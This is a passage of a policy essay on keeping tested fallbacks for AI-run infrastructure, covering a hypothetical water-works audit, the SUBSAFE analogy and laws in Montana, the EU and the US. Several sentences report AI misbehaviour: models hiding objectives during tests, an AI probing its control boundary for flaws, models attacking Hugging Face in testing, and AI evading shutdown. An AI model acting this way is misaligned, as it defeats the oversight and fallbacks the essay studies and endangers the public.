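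Running on the fallback for 24 hours once a year gives up 1/365 of the AI's annual savings, or about 0.3%. Overtime and stress on managers are probably bigger drawbacks.

Simulation costs less than live testing and can cover events that nobody would stage, such as a flood combined with a chlorine leak. But it includes only the conditions people build into it. In the Texas simulations, for example, the gas never ran out. Simulation is useful for choosing the conditions for a live test and for practising decisions, but it is a poor way to find equipment that isn't on the drawings, such as a strainer.

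A plant can build up to a full test in stages. The backup controller can first calculate doses alongside the AI without controlling anything, so that engineers can compare the two. It can then run one of the plant's treatment lines, with that line's water sent to waste. After that it can run the whole plant on a quiet day, and later for as long as a real outage might last. Each stage reveals faults the previous one could not, and a bad result is a reason to stop before the next stage.

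### When to test again

A fallback needs testing both at fixed intervals and after significant changes to the plant, because a change can break it the day after it passes a test. The European investigators' rule for black-start stations requires both kinds of test. That rule suits AI as well, as does the Navy's practice of retesting whatever a repair has disturbed.

| Change | What it may have broken | Test |
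|---|---|---|
| Model update | The switch, if the new model uses other sensors, commands or permissions | Cut the AI off and transfer control, one process at a time |
| Changed process, such as a larger pump or a new chemical | The backup controller's settings and the time available to act | Run the affected process on the fallback at high and low flow |
| Staff turnover | The shift's ability to run the plant by hand | An exercise for each shift with new members |
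| New supplier of AI, computing or chemicals | Independence from the AI, contacts, the right to restore an old version | Compare what the AI and the fallback each depend on, then a full transfer |
| Change to alarms, networks or protection | Detection and switching | Create a fault and time the response from start to finish |

Model updates complicate testing because a supplier may issue one every month. If the fallback doesn't depend on the AI, as in the Simplex design, the plant can skip the full test and retest only the connection between them, which might take an hour. A plant whose AI also tunes the backup controller or schedules its maintenance needs the full test after each update.

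The operator also has to know when an update has happened. Shelby points out that a model supplied through an external interface may change version without notice. The contract can require notice, but the operator can also check on the supplier by running a fixed set of test cases every day and comparing the outputs with the previous day's.

Staff turnover reduces the share of operators who have practised the fallback, so a works needs to set a minimum. If it loses 20% of its operators each year and holds an exercise every three years, only about half of the staff will have taken part in one by the time the next is due. There is then about a 6% chance that nobody on a randomly chosen shift of four has done an exercise. The works could hold exercises more often, or require every shift to include at least two people who have run the plant without the AI in the past year.

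### A specimen audit of a water works

A hypothetical water treatment works the size of Hwaseong can show what an audit might involve. Its AI controls all eight treatment processes. If the AI fails, conventional controllers take over, and a team of four can dose coagulant and chlorine by hand. The works has to meet one requirement: after 30 minutes of wrong dosing, its staff must be able to bring the water back within limits in two hours, then run the works for three days without the AI. The auditors examine only what this requirement depends on, so they don't assess whether the AI saves money.

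The audit team has four members. The leader reports to the utility's board, not to the manager whose budget benefits from the AI. Two others run other water works, so they know where people cut corners. The fourth is a control engineer who has never worked for the AI's supplier or the firm that installed it. The supplier answers questions but has no say in the findings. Sullivan told Congress that officials discuss and resolve dissenting opinions before they certify a submarine, and the audit follows the same rule. If one auditor disagrees, the report includes the disagreement and the board must answer it.

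The auditors look at every step of the recovery path.

| Step | Evidence they accept | How they check it |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Calibration record for a cloudiness sensor the AI doesn't use | Put a sample of known cloudiness in the sensor |
| Switch | Record of the last transfer, list of the AI's permissions | Cut the AI off, then try to change a pump setting with its credentials |
| Run (controllers) | Settings signed off after the latest change to the plant | Compare them with the pumps actually installed |
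| Run (power) | Log of generator tests | Compare it with the engine's hour counter and fuel deliveries |
| Run (people) | Names and dates from exercises | Ask the shift on duty to set a dose by hand |
| Restore | Saved copy of the model and its settings | Load it on a separate computer and run cases with known answers |

In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) don't accept an AI's own test scores as evidence that it is safe. They call a safety claim "fragile" if an independent party can't reproduce the check behind it, or if the evidence doesn't support the conclusion drawn from it. Their main example is the claim that a model has no hidden objective. A model that hides one during tests leaves the same record as a model that has none, so more tests of its behaviour can't distinguish the two. They propose examining the model's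 internal workings, but admit the methods are not yet mature.

Another team can repeat a test of the fallback by cutting the AI off again the next week and observing what happens. Even if they get the same result, a one-hour test wouldn't support a claim that the fallback works for three days.

Auditors need to check records against something the record-keeper doesn't control. At Bradken, the foundry whose laboratory director falsified steel tests for the Navy, about half of the results were false. An inspector who independently retested five castings chosen at random would have had a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of picking at least one with a false record. Reading five more test cards would not have revealed the falsification. Rare falsification is much harder to catch. If 2% of records are false, checking 20 will find a false one only about a third of the time, so auditors should concentrate on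 the records that matter most to recovery.

The auditors then run the live exercise, on a dry day that the shift doesn't know in advance. On one treatment line, with its water going to waste, they make the AI dose 30% too little coagulant. They time how long it takes for the independent alarm to sound, for somebody to act and for the water to return to within limits. After that they cut the AI off from the whole works for 24 hours, so that the night shift has to run it too. Every few years, the works has to run without the AI for the full three days.

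Testers can't produce a storm on demand, so they feed the backup controller the sensor readings from the worst storm on record and compare its doses with the ones that laboratory tests had shown to be right. The report has to label this test as a simulation.

The invented audit produces five findings.

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The cloudiness sensor's calibration is three weeks overdue, but it reads correctly | Correct within 30 days |
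| Two of the four night operators have never dosed by hand | No AI control at night until a trained colleague joins the shift |
| The log lists 12 one-hour generator tests, but the hour counter advanced by only nine hours | Permission withdrawn until independent staff repeat the tests |
| The backup controller has the settings for a pump the works replaced last year, and doses too little | Permission withdrawn until it passes a new live test |
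| The AI's credentials can change the alarm threshold | Permission withdrawn until engineers remove the access and check past changes |

Permission to run on AI ends when the recovery path fails a test, or when nobody can tell whether it would pass. The generator log is an example of the second case. The generator may be in perfect condition, but three of its tests apparently never took place, and the person who signed for them may also have signed for other checks that never happened. Shelby likewise wants firms to treat a fallback that exists only on paper as a finding of the highest importance. An overdue calibration on a working sensor should not stop the AI, because staff would soon learn to hide such lapses.

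Withdrawing permission is harder for a waterworks than for the Navy, which can keep a submarine in port, because the city still needs water. The audit has also found that the backup controller doesn't work, so switching to it at once would cause the harm that the audit is meant to prevent. The works therefore has to agree in advance what withdrawal means. In this case, the AI stops controlling coagulant and only recommends doses, which an operator compares with laboratory tests before applying them. The works also calls in extra staff, reduces its flow and keeps the reservoirs as full as it can. If it can't do even that, the AI may stay in control for up to 72 hours while engineers repair the controller, but only with the signature of someone outside the works.

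After the repair, the controller has to run the treatment line again, with the auditors watching, before permission is restored. The works keeps the record of that test for as long as the plant is in service.

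## What laws and official guidance require

The audit of the invented water works was voluntary. A real works might or might not have a legal duty to do something similar, depending on its country and industry. The rules are easier to compare by asking whether a fallback must exist, whether people must be able to take over, whether somebody must test the arrangement, and who checks compliance.

### Guidance from nine agencies

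CISA and ASD's ACSC issued their guidance on AI in operational technology in December 2025 with seven other agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. It calls for every process that uses AI to have a conventional or manual fallback, with thresholds for switching to it, and warns against letting language models make safety decisions.

The agencies also want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a human in the loop. Where an AI changes control logic as it runs, a safety threshold or a reading from another sensor should trigger human intervention. Emergency procedures should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. When buying equipment, operators should ask whether it can work without a constant internet connection, and the contract should let them decide when the equipment's AI features are on.

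The guidance on testing is mostly about the AI, which operators should try on a test rig, then on realistic equipment, and only then in the live plant. None of these steps involves running the plant on the fallback. An operator could follow the guidance closely and still have a backup controller set up for last year's pump, as in the hypothetical audit.

All of this guidance is voluntary, and nobody inspects plants for compliance with it. An insurer or a court may still use it to judge whether an operator took reasonable care, but usually after an accident.

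### Montana's two versions

Montana came close to making a recovery path a legal duty in 2025. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is mainly meant to protect people's freedom to own and use computers, but as introduced it also had a section on critical infrastructure that an AI controls wholly or partly. That section would have required the operator to be able to disable the AI's control and "revert to human control within a reasonable amount of time", and to consider what a shutdown might disrupt.

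A third duty would have required operators to have a policy that included a fallback and a redundancy plan, so that they could keep the facility running without the AI. They would have had to review the policy every year and test it.

For that draft, the answer to the first three questions was yes, though it didn't name anyone to check. It also didn't define "reasonable". A reasonable time would be minutes at most for the five-metre tank in the earlier example, but a city with full reservoirs could wait for hours.

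An amended text from the Montana Legislature limited the section's shutdown duty to "critical" AI. A later amendment removed the duty, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), and the governor signed the act on 16 April 2025.

Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduces the one paragraph that remains. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system", and must consider a recognised framework in doing so, such as the one from NIST, the US standards institute. A plan the operator has already prepared under federal requirements is enough.

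The NIST framework recommends having ways to disengage an AI that misbehaves, so an operator who followed it closely might have part of a recovery path. But the law only requires the policy to consider the framework. The AI is already running by the time anyone writes the policy, and adding an independent sensor or a manual setting on a pump at that point costs more than including it in the original design.

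Montana's act covers 22 kinds of facility, including power plants and water systems, but it may not cover much of the AI in them. The final text defines critical AI as AI that makes a "consequential decision" or is a substantial factor in one, but it doesn't define that phrase. It also exempts AI intended for a narrow procedural task, and a utility could argue that adjusting a coagulant dose every five minutes is such a task. The act names no regulator to read the policy and sets no penalty for not having a policy.

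The change may also make it harder for Montana to add a stricter rule later. Under the act, any state restriction on the lawful use of computers must be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, which is a very difficult standard to meet. One such interest listed in the original bill was making sure that an AI-controlled facility can be shut down and returned to human control. In the enacted version, that item covers only making sure that the facility develops a risk management policy. The list isn't exhaustive, so an agency could still defend a rule requiring tested fallbacks, but it couldn't cite the original wording, which would have been its best argument.

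Some supporters of Montana's law still credit it with requirements that were in the bill as introduced but are not in the final law. The Mackinac Center (2026), a Michigan think tank, for example, says Montana requires a shutdown mechanism and an annual review.

### Other states

Ohio, South Carolina and New Hampshire have considered similar bills, but none of the three copied Montana's original duty. The South Carolina General Assembly's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) repeats Montana's enacted paragraph almost word for word, including its reference to "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently a slip for ISO/IEC 42001. The bill was in committee in January 2026.

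The Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act* is somewhat stricter in the version that a House committee approved. The operator would need the policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards, and the policy would have to conform to a recognised framework, not just consider it. The bill still wouldn't require a fallback.

New Hampshire's bill mentioned a risk management policy only as an example of an interest that could justify a restriction, according to the text in the New Hampshire Liberty Alliance's *HB1124 (2026) Detail* (2026). The bill did not become law, and legislators sent it for further study, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). ALEC, a group that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, takes the same approach in its *Right to Compute Act*. A state that adopted the model bill unchanged would not require operators even to write a risk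 management policy.

California's legislators tried a different approach, based on human oversight. A 2025 bill on AI in critical infrastructure stalled in the state Assembly, and Senator Jerry McNerney introduced a narrower one for electricity and gas in February 2026, according to DiFeliciantonio (2026), in *California lawmaker is trying again on AI in infrastructure*. According to a summary on CalMatters, utilities would have to give qualified staff a way to change or override the AI's output. Before a high-risk system went live, the utility would also have to file a safety plan with a state energy regulator and run the system in a staging mode.

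Unlike Montana's, California's SB 1011 would require that a regulator receive a document before the AI took control. But the bill provides for an override, which is not the same as a fallback. McNerney had it moved to the inactive file on 28 May 2026 (LegiScan, *CA SB1011*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, places its strictest duties on AI it classes as high-risk. In critical infrastructure, this category covers AI used as a "safety component" in running digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

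Article 14, on human oversight, requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The article mentions a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't ban full automation. The oversight measures can include built-in limits that the AI cannot override. Organisations that use the AI must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

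Those duties cover some of the seven conditions for a takeover, notably authority. They require a way to stop the AI but do not require that the plant can keep running without it.

Article 15, on robustness, is the closest the Act comes to requiring a fallback. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may use redundancy to achieve this, which may include backup or fail-safe plans, but they can choose another method. The Act also requires developers to test the AI, but it doesn't require a plant to show that it can run without the AI. For infrastructure AI, the developer normally assesses its own compliance, and national authorities can investigate later.

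Voluntary standards are more specific. Sharma and Pursiainen describe two documents from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. One discusses protecting AI-controlled equipment with safety functions that don't use AI. The other covers transferring control and verifying that a system remains controllable.

### Which infrastructure AI counts

Much of the AI in plants may fall outside these articles. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a law firm's briefing on draft European Commission guidelines, lists three conditions that must all hold for AI to be high-risk on critical-infrastructure grounds. The AI must be intended as a safety component, it must serve one of the listed kinds of infrastructure, and a government must have designated its user as a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

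The draft guidelines include examples:

| High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|
| AI that monitors traffic and adjusts the lights | AI that analyses traffic but doesn't directly change the signals |
| AI used as a pressure sensor in water monitoring | AI that predicts gas pipeline maintenance while separate safety systems keep working |
| AI that detects anomalies in critical grid functions | AI that forecasts electricity demand while other systems handle safety |

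In the gas and electricity examples on the right, separate safety systems help keep the AI out of the high-risk class. This is sensible, and it rewards operators for keeping protection independent. But the exemption assumes that the separate systems work, and the AI Act then doesn't require anyone to test them.

An AI that doses coagulant is hard to classify because its developer can say that it exists to save chemicals. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment, explains that AI intended solely for optimisation, efficiency or automation doesn't perform a safety function, and that the developer determines the intended purpose. But the amended definition of a safety component, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, also covers a component whose failure endangers people's health and safety.

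That second route could matter more than the first for AI that runs a plant. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, it can cover systems that seem unrelated to safety. McCann FitzGerald reads the draft more narrowly, as excluding AI that only optimises. The broader reading fits the risk better because a wrong dose can make people ill, but developers have an obvious reason to prefer the narrower one.

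### The new dates

The duties for high-risk infrastructure AI were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms. Cooley reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. Legislators said they postponed the duties because the technical standards were late and national authorities had been slow to set up the system for checking compliance.

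Systems already in use on 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, McCann FitzGerald reports, but those used by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private utility that installs an AI in November 2027 could therefore run it for years without meeting Articles 14 and 15, while a competitor that installs the same product a month later would have to comply. The exemption also gives the first utility a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the AI easier to replace.

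### Rules that do require tests

The EU already holds banks, insurers and other financial firms to a stricter standard under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025. The act covers the computer systems these firms depend on, including AI, though it isn't specifically about AI.

Firms must have plans for continuing critical functions when their systems fail. They have to test the plans at least once a year, and again after substantive changes to the systems behind those functions. All but the smallest firms must also test switching from the main system to the backup. A firm that relies on an outside supplier for a critical function also needs a tested plan for leaving that supplier. Internal auditors review the recovery plans, and financial supervisors can demand evidence and impose penalties.

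DORA's test schedule is close to the one that suits an AI-run plant, but a firm could comply even if its backup were a second copy of the same model, with the same faults. DORA also doesn't generally require staff to be able to do the model's work by hand.

The nearest equivalent for a physical system is the US standard for restoring the power grid. Transmission operators must have a restoration plan approved by a regional coordinator, train their control-room staff in it every year, and have each black-start generator tested at least once every three years. These rules are binding, and violations can lead to fines. Their main weakness, which the Texas review revealed, is that a generator can pass the test without starting another power station.

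Legislators and regulators originally wrote both sets of rules for services whose interruption would do great damage, whatever the cause, and not specifically for AI. That is why the rules concentrate on recovery.

### Bills before the US Congress

Federal proposals in 2026 have focused on the companies that develop the most capable models. Draft legislation circulated in June would not directly cover most organisations that use AI, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). A Senate bill would give the National Security Agency access to the most capable models, as the law firm King & Spalding explains.

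The AI Kill Switch Act is the most relevant to recovery. A bipartisan group in the House proposed it after OpenAI's models attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during internal testing. The bill would require developers to ensure that their systems can be shut down immediately, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026). The Homeland Security secretary would decide when to stop or slow a model after consulting two other senior officials. An article posted by Congressman Ted Lieu's office lists possible triggers, including attempts by an AI to evade shutdown, at least ten deaths, or damage of at least $100 million.

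Such an order could remove a dangerous model quickly, but it would also simultaneously cut off all the plant operators who rely on that model, perhaps because of something it did in an unrelated industry. Those operators therefore have a greater need for their own fallbacks when the government can shut a model down effectively.

None of these proposals is known to require plant operators to keep a tested fallback. On 19 November, three members of the House released only an outline of another bipartisan AI safety bill (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Any bill that hasn't passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced in the next one.

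| Rule | Must a fallback exist? | Must people be able to take over? | Must anyone test it? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine-agency guidance (voluntary) | Recommended | Recommended as an option | Only the AI | Nobody |
| Montana bill as introduced | Yes | Yes | Yes | Nobody named |
| Montana law | No | No | No | Nobody named |
| EU AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Optional | They must be able to stop the AI | Only the AI | The developer, then national authorities |
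| DORA (EU finance) | Yes | Not by hand | Every year and after substantive changes | Internal auditors and financial supervisors |
| US grid restoration standard | Yes | Yes, with yearly training | Generators every three years | Regional coordinators and the grid regulators |
| AI Kill Switch Act (pending) | No known duty | No known duty | No known duty | Homeland Security could order a shutdown |

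## Does the SUBSAFE approach carry over to AI?

SUBSAFE requires proof that a submarine can recover from flooding. Neither the EU's AI Act nor Montana's law requires a plant to prove that it can recover from losing its AI. Legislators who wanted to add such a duty would need to know whether the approach works outside a navy. The argument that it does has five premises:

1. People can list the harmful end states of an operation, even if they can't list every way its AI might fail.
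2. They can draw a boundary around the parts that recovery depends on.
3. They can get checkable evidence about the fallback, even if they can't get it about the AI.
4. Someone independent can stop the operation or take the AI out of it.
5. The protection is worth what it costs.

If all five hold, an operator can certify the operation without certifying the AI.

### Listing the harms

Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that engineers can often limit the consequences of an accident without a complete list of its causes. Their example is a ship's designer, who can provide lifeboats without predicting every cause of sinking. SUBSAFE relies on the same idea. A waterworks could too, because it has few harmful end states: too little disinfectant, too much of some chemical, low pressure or no water at all.

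Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues seem to disagree in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025). They compare how risk is modeled in nuclear power, aviation, cyber-security, finance and submarines. In one common method, engineers choose a fixed list of severe but credible accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, and show that the plant would survive each one. Touzet and colleagues consider this unworkable for advanced AI because general-purpose models can behave in too many ways, develop abilities nobody predicted and find ways around safety rules. But their objection is to listing what an AI might do. The list of what can go wrong with drinking water is much shorter and stays the same when the supplier replaces the model.

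Open-ended tasks are a harder problem. An AI agent with access to a company's email, payments and customer records could cause losses that nobody had thought to list. Some would also be permanent. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that nobody can recover a secret once it has been disclosed.

Making the list more abstract doesn't help. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) names three end states: extinction, the irreversible collapse of civilisation and the permanent loss of human influence over the future. An engineer can't tell from these what fallback to build. People could also lose their influence gradually by delegating more and more decisions, without any single failure that would trigger the fallback.

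A better answer is to restrict what the agent can do. If it can only read maintenance records and propose repairs, the list of harms is short again, as long as the restrictions hold. If a company can't shorten the list without making the agent useless, the first premise fails and nobody should certify the operation.

### Software that changes every week

An AI's supplier may update it every week. If each update invalidated the plant's certificate, the plant would rarely have a valid one. But if the AI stays outside the certification boundary, the plant only has to retest the connection to the fallback after an update.

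Software inside the boundary is more troublesome because the fallback's own controller also needs security updates, which can do great damage. In the 2024 CrowdStrike crash, which Bloomfield and Rushby mention, a security company's faulty update disabled computers around the world. Suppose each update has a 1 in 200 chance of disabling the fallback without anyone noticing. The chance of this happening at least once in a year is about 23% with weekly updates and 2% with quarterly updates. The fallback's software should therefore be small and isolated enough to need few updates, and the operator should test it after each one.

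Unlike seawater, an AI might also look for the weakest part of the boundary, or an attacker might use it to do so, and no update schedule can remove this difference. Operators can deny the AI access to everything inside the boundary, but an AI that is good at finding software flaws might get in anyway. The more capable AI becomes, the stronger the reason to prefer fallbacks that contain no software, such as a spring that closes a valve.

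### Evidence that other companies hold

Good evidence is easier to get for a fallback than for an AI. Seth and Sankarapu reject behavioural tests as proof that a model has no hidden objective, but they think such tests are often adequate for narrow, well-specified properties. One such property is whether a backup controller closes a valve within 20 seconds.

The type of fallback matters too. Bloomfield and Rushby compare a simple guard, such as the monitor in a Simplex design, with a second system built by different developers to do the same job. A guard that engineers can check thoroughly improves both safety and confidence in that safety. The second system probably improves safety as well, but nobody can say by how much, so it adds less confidence.

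The Navy can demand evidence because it is the customer for every submarine. A water utility might rent its AI from one company, which runs it on a second company's computers, and buy its controllers from a third, and none of these companies has to show the utility its records.

But the Navy doesn't do all the work itself. Leveson says 40,000 people work in the submarine safety programme, many of them for private contractors. The Navy strictly limits which organisations may do SUBSAFE work, and its headquarters must receive a first report of any significant compliance problem within 24 hours. The Navy also sends reports of serious problems to every facility in the programme. Utilities could copy some of this by negotiating contracts together and sharing the results of failed tests.

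A works can also get the most important evidence without any supplier's help, by disconnecting the AI and running on the fallback. But it can't easily find out whether two suppliers' products contain the same component, so common-cause failures would remain the hardest to rule out.

### Commercial pressure

Leveson thinks that most of what made SUBSAFE successful could work in private industry, and that the main difference is in the organisation's basic goals. When the Navy's programme managers complain that SUBSAFE will prevent them from delivering submarines, senior leaders back SUBSAFE. A company whose AI saves it money every day has a strong reason to overrule anyone who wants to switch it off.

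Public agencies face similar pressure. Before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave its shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down to a launch deadline, while managers said safety came first. According to Dulac and colleagues, the shuttle had just over 4,000 components in its most critical categories, and at any time more than 3,000 waivers allowed it to fly with unresolved problems. An official's right to refuse offers little protection if exceptions become normal. The Navy also gave in to pressure when it sent the Scorpion to sea without a certificate.

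Seth and Sankarapu describe a similar retreat in California's rules for AI developers. The governor vetoed a bill that would have required a shutdown mechanism and a third-party safety assessment. The law that replaced it requires neither, and relies on disclosure and incident reports.

Commercial aviation is the best evidence that a profit-making industry can accept a rule like SUBSAFE's. Touzet and colleagues describe how an aircraft's designers must demonstrate that it can still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however unlikely that failure is. This is a recoverability requirement, and private companies comply because they can't sell the aircraft otherwise. Most AI-run plants have no regulator with that kind of power, but in principle they could.

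### When the AI is better than its fallback

Besides costing money, SUBSAFE made critical parts such as seawater piping harder to get in the 1960s, which Leveson attributes to its quality requirements and more intensive inspections. AI operators would have to pay for idle equipment, extra staff and tests. But the most serious drawback arises when the AI does the job better than anything that could replace it.

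A submarine that surfaces in an emergency gives up its mission, which is usually a small loss, but a hospital has to keep treating its patients. Suppose an AI sets drug doses in a group of hospitals, and 10 patients a year die of dosing errors. If the fallback is for staff to set doses without the AI, and 20 patients a year would die that way, each day on the fallback causes an average of 10 ÷ 365, or about 0.027, additional deaths.

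Suppose also that the AI fails badly once in ten years, and that such a failure would kill 50 people without a fallback but only five with one. The fallback saves 45 ÷ 10 = 4.5 lives a year. The hospitals could therefore spend up to

4.5 ÷ (10 ÷ 365) ≈ 164 days a year

on it before it did more harm than good. Two days of practice a year would be easy to justify. If the AI failed badly only once in 1,000 years, the limit would be 1.6 days.

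The same numbers show when to switch on a mere suspicion. If p is the chance that the AI really has failed, switching is right when

p × 45 > (1 − p) × lives lost by switching needlessly.

Being able to restore the AI quickly makes a needless switch much less harmful, so the hospitals can act on a smaller chance of failure. If engineers can clear the AI within a day, a needless switch causes an average of 0.027 deaths, and the hospitals should switch even if the chance of a real failure is only 0.1%. If clearing it takes a month, a needless switch causes an average of 0.8 deaths, and they should wait until the chance is about 2%.

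So the AI's superiority is a good reason to keep periods on the fallback short, but not to go without a fallback. It also affects how a regulator can enforce the rules, because suspending the hospitals' AI for a year after a failed exercise would lead to ten more deaths. It would be better to impose a fine, require extra staff on standby or ban the hospitals from giving the AI more work.

Operators can also improve the fallback. The hospitals might keep the previous version of the AI ready, along with fixed dosing rules in case that version fails too. The older version would protect patients from a faulty update, though it would probably share many of the new one's blind spots.

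Sometimes the gap is too wide to close. If the AI lets the hospitals treat twice as many patients as their staff could manage without it, the hospitals have no fallback for half of those patients. They need to consider this before they admit the extra patients.

### Can safeguards make a system less safe?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that systems with both high interactive complexity and tight coupling will have accidents that nobody can foresee or prevent. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't readily understand. Tight coupling means that trouble spreads before anyone can contain it. Perrow also argued that adding safeguards to such a system may make things worse, because they add complexity. One of his examples, which Dulac and colleagues retell, is the Fermi reactor in Michigan.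 In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

*The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (Sagan, 2004) applied similar reasoning to proposals for more guards at American nuclear sites after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) summarises Sagan's three reasons why adding safeguards can backfire. The new safeguard may fail along with the old one. People check less carefully when they know others are checking too. And people who feel safer take more risks. Norman's example of careless checking is NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed in 2004, apparently because switches were installed upside down, even though more than 100 people had taken part in its reviews. He adds that dedicated workers will bypass any safeguard that stops them from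 doing their work.

A fallback also needs a device to determine when to use it. Downer (2009), in *When Failure is an Option*, points out that designers can't solve the problem of that device failing by duplicating it, because they would then need another device to select between the duplicates. At some point they have to rely on a single part, which in an AI-run plant may be the monitor.

These are good warnings, but they don't show that a particular safeguard does more harm than good. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) shows how much the effect of adding guards depends on the assumed numbers. In Sagan's illustration, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. The team's overall effectiveness peaks at 84% with two guards and falls to zero with six. Bunn instead assumes that each additional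 guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15% of its current level, so the team's effectiveness peaks at about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. If the reduction is 5% instead of 15%, the team's effectiveness gets close to 100% and stays there as many more guards are added.

Neither of them had data to show which curve was right. A later simulation in *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms, but its results also depended on the assumptions its author built into the model. Bunn recommended measuring the effect in exercises with mock attackers. Plant operators can similarly test the whole recovery path instead of assuming that each additional safeguard helps.

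Dulac and colleagues have a more basic objection to Perrow: he considers only redundancy as a way to make a system safer. Engineers can also simplify a system or loosen its coupling. Air traffic controllers, for example, divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft well apart, which leaves time to correct a mistake. Perrow later recommended something similar in *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity*, where he proposes dividing systems into units with monitored links between them. He also wants designers to include safety measures from the start, because later additions cause a disproportionate share of accidents.

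This reply poses a problem for SUBSAFE as well as for Perrow. Dulac and colleagues rank protection systems and redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to make something safe, and prefer to remove the hazard. For the tank in the earlier example, that could mean fitting a narrower inlet pipe before paying for a faster fallback.

The Thresher's strainers are the kind of safeguard Perrow warned about. He and his critics would probably agree that a fallback should make the operation simpler or give people more time. A reservoir or a spring-loaded valve does this, but adding a second AI, and a third to decide between them, does neither.

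### False confidence

A Boeing 747 can fly fairly safely on one of its four engines. The aviation industry used to trust these backups so much that it regarded losing all four engines as practically impossible and trained no one for it. According to Downer, pilots learned to treat any sign of it as an instrument fault. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and all four engines stopped. They restarted only after the aircraft had lost enough height to leave the ash.

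The loss of a Milstar military satellite in 1999 shows the same problem in an organisation. Someone entered −0.1992476 instead of −1.992476 in the rocket's software. Several organisations were responsible for finding such errors, and signs of this one appeared before launch, but nobody recognised what they meant. The satellite ended up in a useless orbit, at a cost of more than $1.2 billion including the launcher. Leveson concludes that the number of checks had made people complacent.

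A plant with a certified fallback might likewise let its AI run closer to the limits, or cut the night shift. Suppose the fallback copes with 99% of the failures it was designed for, but 5% of all failures are of some other kind. The share that ends in harm is then

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 6%.

The fallback reduces serious accidents to about a seventeenth, so the AI would have to fail about 17 times as often to cancel the benefit. Ordinary carelessness probably wouldn't raise the failure rate that much. But a certificate might persuade a company to use AI where it would never have risked it before, such as in all eight processes at a works instead of one. The certificate should therefore specify which processes the AI may run, within what limits and with how many staff on duty, and lapse if any of these change.

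The Navy assumes that complacency will keep coming back. Everyone at headquarters who works on SUBSAFE, from apprentices to admirals, attends yearly training that includes a video about the loss of the Thresher. An AI operator could start by investigating every real use of the fallback as a failure, rather than taking it as proof that the system works.

### Other ways to make AI safe to use

One alternative is to assure the AI itself with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Bloomfield and Rushby favour safety cases but worry about complacency and confirmation bias. They want the people writing a case to record every doubt and either refute it or openly accept it as a remaining risk.

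Touzet and colleagues argue that a safety case can't replace a risk model, which traces how a hazard could lead to harm and estimates how likely and severe that harm would be. Both methods can address dangers that a plant's fallback doesn't, such as an AI that helps criminals. But both depend on understanding the AI, which its developers only partly understand.

All five industries that Touzet and colleagues studied guarantee protection against some accidents and estimate the probability of others. Even submarine engineers have estimated the likelihood of fires from new lithium-ion batteries. Touzet and colleagues think advanced AI needs both approaches, and hope that research into provably safe AI will provide the guarantees. For a physical operation, a tested fallback can provide some of those guarantees now, and a risk model can help engineers find failures that the fallback would miss.

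Another option is to have AI advise operators instead of controlling the process directly. This removes part of the hazard, so it fits the order of preference that Dulac and colleagues recommend. If direct control would save a plant only 2% more on chemicals than advice would, the extra saving may not cover the cost of a certified fallback. But an operator who accepts every recommendation adds delay and very little protection, and some processes are too fast for people to approve each action.

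Organisations can also prepare a joint response. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and don't adequately cover what happens when it fails. No organisation could manage a large failure alone. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies state in advance what they would do in particular scenarios. The authority in charge would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as 43 waterworks all counting on the same three emergency crews.

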